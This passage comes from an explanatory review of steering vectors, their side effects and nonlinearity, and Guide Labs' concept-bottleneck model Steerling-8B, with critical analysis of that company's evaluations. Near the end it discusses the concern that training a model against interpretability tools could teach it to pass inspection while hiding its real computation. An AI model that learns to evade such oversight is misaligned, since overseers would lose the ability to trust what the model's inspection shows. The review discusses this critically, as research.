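It isn't known how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a fixed rule to the 50 Qwen features most associated with introspective answers. The rule flagged one candidate, which they rejected after reading the text. But it missed their main example, and Qwen's writing had already become repetitive at the steering strengths that changed its style. They also took their labels from a limited set of answers rather than a large body of text, so a broader search might have found the contemplative use of the feature beforehand.

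### Side effects

Steering can change the target behaviour but make the model worse at other things. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote that their studies had consistently found that steering reduced general performance, often by a lot, and that many papers either don't measure this loss or measure it in ways that understate it. Stickland and colleagues found only a modest reduction that year. The size of the loss probably depends on the vector, its strength and the test.

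The trade-off matters in practice when steering models to refuse requests. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) strengthened features connected with refusal, which improved the intended safety behaviour but made the model worse at unrelated tasks. A vector added on every input also acts on harmless questions. Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Developers normally discover side effects by steering and then running many tests. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties of a feature computed before steering. These include crowding (how close the feature's direction is to other directions in the dictionary), how often the feature is active together with other features, and how much its direction would change the logits if it went straight to the output.

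Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. Consistency is the average cosine between a feature's effect on the logits in one context and its average effect over all contexts. Spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold. A regression then predicted both measures for features it had not been trained on. The rank correlations between predicted and actual values were:

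| Model | Consistency | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The predictions were better than those based on how often or how strongly a feature is active, but the most useful property differed between models. Crowding was best in GPT-2, and the direct effect on the logits was best for predicting spread in Pythia and Llama. A developer would therefore have to refit the regression for each model and dictionary, which means steering with a few hundred features first.

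Duan also tested whether the predictions help someone choose features. For each model, Duan used the regression to pick 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly and the same number predicted to steer badly, then compared the two groups on new text. In GPT-2, the "clean" features were better on both measures, consistency and spread relative to the size of the effect. In Pythia, they were reliably better only on consistency. In Llama, their relative spread was about a quarter lower (0.21 instead of 0.28), but they were no more consistent. In Gemma, their spread was only 4% lower.

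Even the features chosen as clean had an average consistency of only 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma, on a version of the measure that ignores the sign of the cosine. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so the effect in a given context had little in common with the feature's average effect. This is partly because Duan deliberately included contexts where the feature is not normally active, but people steer in such contexts too.

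The experiments also used very weak steering, mostly at a strength of 1 and only at the last token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed a strength of 200 to change the style of a Gemma model of the same size, although in a later layer. In GPT-2, the advantage in spread shrank as soon as Duan raised the strength from 1 to 2. Spread counts changes inside the model, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the model still answers other questions correctly.

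### One direction, four tasks

The steering grids suggest that changing the strength can change what a direction does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, deliberately built extreme cases of this. He trained a single vector by gradient descent to steer a language model for four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. At each strength, the vector steers only for the task assigned to that strength. This would be impossible if a longer vector always meant more of the same concept.

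Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer a model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the idea that adding two concept vectors produces text with both concepts. Olah had used these two properties, intensity as length and combination by addition, to define linear representations.

Ordinary neurons are enough to produce both effects. Let *s* be the strength of the vector, and suppose that three neurons in a later layer together compute

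max(0, *s* − 1) − 2 max(0, *s* − 2) + max(0, *s* − 3)

This is 1 when *s* is 2, and 0 when *s* is at most 1 or at least 3. If the three neurons make negative words more likely, the vector produces negative sentiment at a strength of 2 but not at 4. Another three neurons with higher thresholds could respond only around 4 and have a different effect.

Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of the two vectors in the sum. A neuron that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) outputs 0 for either vector alone at a strength of 1, and 1 for both together. If its output promotes a third task and suppresses the other two, the sum steers only toward the third. A large model has enough neurons for gradient descent to find directions where they happen to combine like this.

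One objection is that such vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent could find responses that the model never uses on ordinary text, whereas mean differences and SAE features come from activations that occur. Hewitt sees no reason to call mean differences and SAE features more natural. He argues that the mean of many high-dimensional activations is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while doing less harm to the text. He says that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

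The point about performance doesn't answer the objection, because a vector could steer well by exploiting something the model doesn't normally use. Hewitt's doubts about the alternatives are more convincing. Shukla failed to find matching dictionary features in steering vectors, which fits those doubts, although the dictionary may be at fault. One way to settle the matter would be to look for ordinary text on which the model's activations reach each of the four strengths along Hewitt's direction, and check whether the model then behaves as it does when steered at that strength. If no such text exists, the vector shows how the model responds to artificial inputs but not how it stores concepts.

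There is some evidence that networks can develop strongly nonlinear representations on their own. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences represented position in layers, like an onion. Those networks are quite different from current language models, so Hewitt wanted examples that involved a language model and common steering goals.

Hewitt agrees that linear probes and additive steering often work, and he says that his results don't rule out the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, under which some concepts are directions. The experiments show that unusual directions exist, but they don't measure how common they are among the vectors people use. They do show that we can't assume, without a test, that a vector that works at one strength will have more of the same effect at a higher one, or that two vectors that work separately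 will work together.

### Steering several concepts at once

Evidence is mixed on how well steering vectors combine when nobody has designed them to fail. In the work on persona vectors, vectors for personality traits could be combined by addition, and Beaglehole and colleagues obtained dishonest answers in Shakespearean English by adding two directions. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026) as finding it hard to robustly steer for several concepts, though both also propose techniques that help.

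One difficulty is that a sum of vectors is longer than each of its parts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The cosines between the directions were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. The sum of three unit vectors with these cosines has length

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) = 1.91

Steering with all three features at +500 therefore changes the activation almost as much as steering with one at +1,000. At +500, the three together put philosophical words into 89% of answers about soup recipes, car engines and flat tyres, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none. At +1,000, a fairer comparison, the philosophy feature alone put them into 56%, so much of the apparent effect of combining features came from the larger change to the activation. The answers were also very repetitive both with the three features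 at +500 and with the philosophy feature at +1,000, so the steering had inserted philosophical vocabulary without producing coherent philosophical answers.

When the researchers weakened any one feature by 500, the model still wrote fluent answers about the everyday topics. When they weakened all three, some recipes kept their layout but lost their content, with meaningless codes in place of quantities. The table shows how often these codes appeared for changes of about the same size.

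| What the researchers changed | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The other sets damaged the text too, often more severely, but in different ways. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can fill in content if at least one of the three features is available. Their conclusion is plausible but rests on seven answers, and the difference from the result for the single feature could be due to chance.

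The results on Llama 3.1 8B give less support to the idea that combining features matters in itself. Weakening three features broke the text in 21% of answers to the everyday questions, compared with 12.5% for one feature at the same overall size, a difference that could easily be chance. Changes of that size in random directions broke none of the 120 answers. The particular directions clearly mattered, but combining them may have added little beyond making the overall change larger. An operator who has tested three vectors separately still has to test them together, at the strengths and on the kinds of prompt where they will be used.

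## Models trained to predict through named concepts

All the methods so far look for concepts inside a finished model. A developer can instead choose the concepts first and train the model to predict through them. Each concept then has a name and its own direction in the model's weights, so nobody has to search for it after training.

Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020 and called it a concept bottleneck model. The network first scores the input on a fixed list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone, in the simplest case by computing a weighted sum for each class. Suppose a bird classifier gives a picture 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.2 for "long beak", and the weights for "robin" are 3 and −2. The robin logit is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.3. A user who sees that the beak is short can set the "long beak" score to 0, which raises the logit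 to 2.7. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels, with a separate loss for each.

A fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything that helps with a prediction, so a strict bottleneck can make a model less accurate. Concept embedding models relaxed the bottleneck in 2022 to recover accuracy. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues extended the design to generative models and added unlabelled concepts to capture information that the named ones miss. More recent image models, such as *FaCT* (2025) and *PCBM-ReD* (2026), are also designed to keep predictions traceable to concepts with less loss of accuracy.

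### Concept leakage

A concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't mention, a problem known as concept leakage. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose its score is 0.9 for articles about men and 0.8 for articles about women. A person would read both scores as "about sport", but a later weight of 10 turns the 0.1 difference into a difference of 1 in a logit. The model's predictions can then depend on gender even though every explanation attributes them to sport.

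Removing the "sports" concept would still change the output by exactly the predicted amount, so checking only this amount can't reveal the leak. Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the second stage on the true concept labels, which contain no hidden information, instead of the predicted scores. However, a second stage trained only this way doesn't receive predicted scores until the model is in use, when they are its only input.

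### How Steerling-8B works

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that uses the design. All the measurements below are the company's own. The weights are public, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a small Nvidia computer, but running it is a much weaker check than repeating the company's tests.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text in earlier blocks. Guide Labs chose this design partly because many concepts span several tokens.

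To get a list of concepts and text labelled with them, Guide Labs first had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, write short tags for 44 million passages. The company grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the remaining clusters, and the company merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 labels, nearly all of them for topics. A smaller model then labelled the training text.

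In a blind test of 34 concepts, people rated how well names fit the words most typical of each concept's passages. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The automatic names therefore seem reasonable, but the labels on individual passages are noisier, and a judge model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average. The blind test concerns the training text, so it provides no evidence about the directions that Steerling learned.

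The concept module sits between the model's last layer and the map to logits. It splits the final state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The first part, *k̂*, is a sum of the labelled concepts' directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The second, *û*, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual *ε* is whatever remains. To keep explanations short, the final version uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token. If *w* is the output vector for a token, its logit is

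*k̂*·*w* + *û*·*w* + *ε*·*w*

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept.

Guide Labs trained the module together with the rest of the model, using four losses:

- The language modelling loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens.
- The concept loss rewards detecting the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its strengths for single tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
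- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts.

The company also dropped the residual at random during training so that the model would rely on it less. To limit leakage, the company often replaced *k̂* with the version computed from the true labels. When it phased out this replacement completely in a smaller model, the model predicted text equally well, but its concept directions matched their names less closely. Training a model to predict text evidently does little to make a direction keep the meaning of its name. A judge model looked at the tokens that each direction promoted most and rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when training kept using the true labels half the time. The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.77.

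Guide Labs's model has nearly 135,000 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they have to overlap. The company's claim that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because every concept has its own direction is therefore too strong. The unlabelled directions are especially crowded because the model, to save memory, builds all of them from the same 256 vectors, so they lie in a subspace of at most 256 dimensions.

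### The contribution score

The sum of logits is exact whatever the concepts are. Guide Labs defines the residual as *h* minus the other two parts, so the three parts would add up to *h* even if every concept direction were random. An SAE on the final state, with its reconstruction error added back, gives an equally exact sum. The more informative question is how much of each prediction comes from the concepts. Guide Labs measures this with a contribution score:

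score = (|*k̂*·*w*| + |*û*·*w*|) / (|*k̂*·*w*| + |*û*·*w*| + |*ε*·*w*|)

Suppose the three terms for a token are 1.2, 2.0 and −0.8:

| Part | Contribution to the logit | Share of total magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | 1.2 | 30% |
| Unlabelled concepts | 2.0 | 50% |
| Residual | −0.8 | 20% |
| Total | 2.4 | 100% |

The score is 80%, although labelled concepts supply only 30% of the magnitude, because it adds the labelled and unlabelled parts together. Steerling-8B's average of 87.6% on held-out text therefore doesn't show how much of the prediction passes through concepts that had names before training.

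The unlabelled concepts get names only afterwards, from the tokens they promote most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. A coherence score computed from the model's representations was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 for the unlabelled concepts, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones, but a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. Like the names given to SAE features, the names of the unlabelled concepts are guesses that need testing.

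Another weakness of the score is that it counts contributions that add the same amount to every logit, even though these leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the labelled concepts add 3 to both "yes" and "no", the unlabelled ones add nothing, and the residual adds 0.5 to "yes" and subtracts 0.5 from "no". The score for "yes" is 3/3.5, or 86%, even though only the residual makes "yes" more likely than "no".

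Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the concepts together carry most of the information those tests require. However, when the company trained a smaller model without a residual from the start, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would give 25%. A strict bottleneck therefore still lowers accuracy, even with over 100,000 unlabelled concepts to capture what the named ones miss.

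### Accuracy and scale

Guide Labs trained small diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without the module, using up to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, to measure how much the module itself reduces performance. It concludes that the reduction is small and doesn't grow with scale. One reason to expect this is that, for a fixed list of concepts, the module's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B.

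The fitted curves are less conclusive. Each curve for the best achievable loss is fitted to only four levels of compute. Adding the module raised the exponent for the best model size from 0.53 to 0.62 in next-token models but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.50 in diffusion models. The fits even imply that, with unlimited compute, next-token models would reach a lower loss with the module (1.19) than without it (1.86). The company explains that the large concept list handicaps the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

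Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these small models. The fit predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. All four of the company's interpretability measures improved with compute among the small models, though with a lot of scatter. At full size, the independence measure was better than predicted, but the contribution score was 0.876, below the predicted 0.919.

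The table compares Steerling-8B with other base models, meaning models without chat training. The average covers seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 |

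The other six models average 57.8. Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, close to the company's figure of roughly 10%, and 15.7 points below the best of them. Guide Labs says these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, which could account for much of the gap. They also differ in their training data, and most are not diffusion models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Measuring that would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept module.

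### Steering and suppression

To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs scales its direction to length one, giving *e*, and adds *γe* to the activation at every masked position. It does this in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The steering strength is

*γ* = *τ* / (largest value of *e*·*w* over all tokens)

so that each concept's direct effect on its most favoured token is the same amount, *τ*. If the largest value is 0.5 and *τ* is 10, *γ* is 20. To combine concepts, the company adds their directions and rescales the sum to length one, so the combined vector is no longer than a single one.

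To suppress a concept, Guide Labs uses a negative *γ* and also edits the logits directly. Subtracting the concept's direction from the logits would also promote every token whose output vector points away from it. In one test with a concept for publishing, subtraction made the unrelated tokens "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Guide Labs therefore lowers each logit by *s* × max(0, *e*·*w*), where *s* is the suppression strength. If *s* is 3, the logit of a token with *e*·*w* = 2 falls by 6, and the logit of a token with *e*·*w* = −1.5 stays the same instead of rising by 4.5.

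Guide Labs argues that this control is more dependable than ordinary steering because the model already uses the directions. But the exact sum covers only the step from the final state to the logits. It predicts the effect of changing a concept's strength in the module while everything else, including the residual, stays fixed. For example, if a concept's direction has an inner product of 2 with a token's output vector, lowering its strength from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the logit by exactly 1.

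A vector added in earlier layers has no such exact effect, and it can change all three parts of the final state. The tokens the model then fills in also affect later tokens. The direct edit to the logits is predictable, but it is the same whether or not the concept is active, so it works like a penalty on a fixed list of words.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes another form of suppression, which removes a concept's contribution from the sum inside the module. The idea may still appear in the text, because related concepts or the residual may also express it. For example, a model with its concept for tenancy law removed could still discuss a dispute with a landlord through its concepts for housing and contracts.

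Guide Labs found that, after pretraining, steering with the built-in directions often failed for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The company attributes this to the absence of added vectors during training, so it included four short steering phases in a further 150 billion tokens of training. In these phases, one loss trained the module to detect the added concept, and another trained the model to produce words typical of it.

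A shorter experiment only partly supports this explanation. Further training without the steering phases raised the text's rating for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.21 on a scale of 0 to 2. Including the phases raised it slightly more, to 1.24, and raised the text's quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14. The phases had little effect on ordinary benchmarks. Similar training might also make an ordinary model respond better to added vectors. Testing this would help show what the concept module contributes.

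### How well the steering works

The company's main evaluation adapts AxBench. A judge model rates each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept and on its quality, but does not rate instruction following. The table shows averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
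| After pretraining, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. The final model's overall steering score only matched the earlier model's prompting score, and further training may well have improved the response to prompts too. The results therefore don't show that steering through built-in concepts works better than prompting.

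The harmonic means in the table also overstate performance, because Guide Labs averaged each rating over all texts before combining the ratings. If one text scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scored 0 and 2, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though each text's own harmonic mean would be 0. When Guide Labs combined the ratings for each text first, as AxBench does, the final model scored 0.96.

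The same Mistral model wrote the tags, named the concepts and judged the texts, so its ratings may repeat mistakes in the tags and names. It was instructed to judge by meaning, but the steering phases had rewarded typical words, so a text full of them could still be rated too highly. Ratings from people or an unrelated model would help rule out these errors.

Nguyen reports a separate test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A Mistral model again rated the text, apparently also on a scale that ran to 2. Steering raised the average concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783, so the steered text still expressed its concept only weakly on average. Average quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The post calls adding and combining concepts "concept algebra", but these averages come from steering with one concept at a time.

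Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reduced harmful answers by suppressing the concepts behind them, or by copying the pattern of concept strengths from a refusal such as "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, not the model used for concept control.

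That reduction is substantial, but the model still answers nearly three in ten harmful requests. Copying a refusal pattern could also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the operator needs a way to decide when to apply it. A fair test would report both wrongful refusals and harmful answers. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method's reliability.

### The dispute over training for interpretability

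Guide Labs justifies its approach by the limits of studying models after they are trained. The company's chief executive, Adebayo, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. In its technical report, Guide Labs attributes this to ordinary training, which rewards only prediction, so nothing makes a model's activations divide into meaningful units. It cites the weaknesses of probes and SAEs described earlier, including the results for random baselines. Two models with the same accuracy may also work differently inside, so even a correct explanation of one may not apply to the other.

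With a fixed list of concepts, two training runs would share the same names, and each labelled concept would have a known place in the model. But each run would still learn its own directions for them, and the two models could rely on the concepts to different degrees. The list also omits any concept its makers missed, so finding those concepts depends on the unlabelled part of the model.

Critics worry that training a model to look interpretable could make its explanations less trustworthy. A short 2026 forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, compares the module to an SAE placed before the output and calls its training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to pass inspection while its real computation goes unobserved. The post suggests that Steerling's concepts might have no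 causal effect on its decisions.

The objection in that form is wrong about the last step, because the concept contributions are part of the logits and changing one changes the output. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' names and to earlier layers. The experiment with true labels showed that directions can stop matching their names without making text prediction worse. The post gives no evidence that Steerling's concepts hide a different computation, but the exact sum doesn't rule this out. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

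In one of the company's own examples, Steerling was asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, and it advised spreading the risk. The top concepts for part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the answer's subject and style, but not how the model arrived at its advice. Similarly, in the earlier prompt about Dallas, a concept for Texan cities could contribute to the logit for "Austin" whichever way the model found the answer. Telling the two ways apart would still require interventions in the earlier layers.
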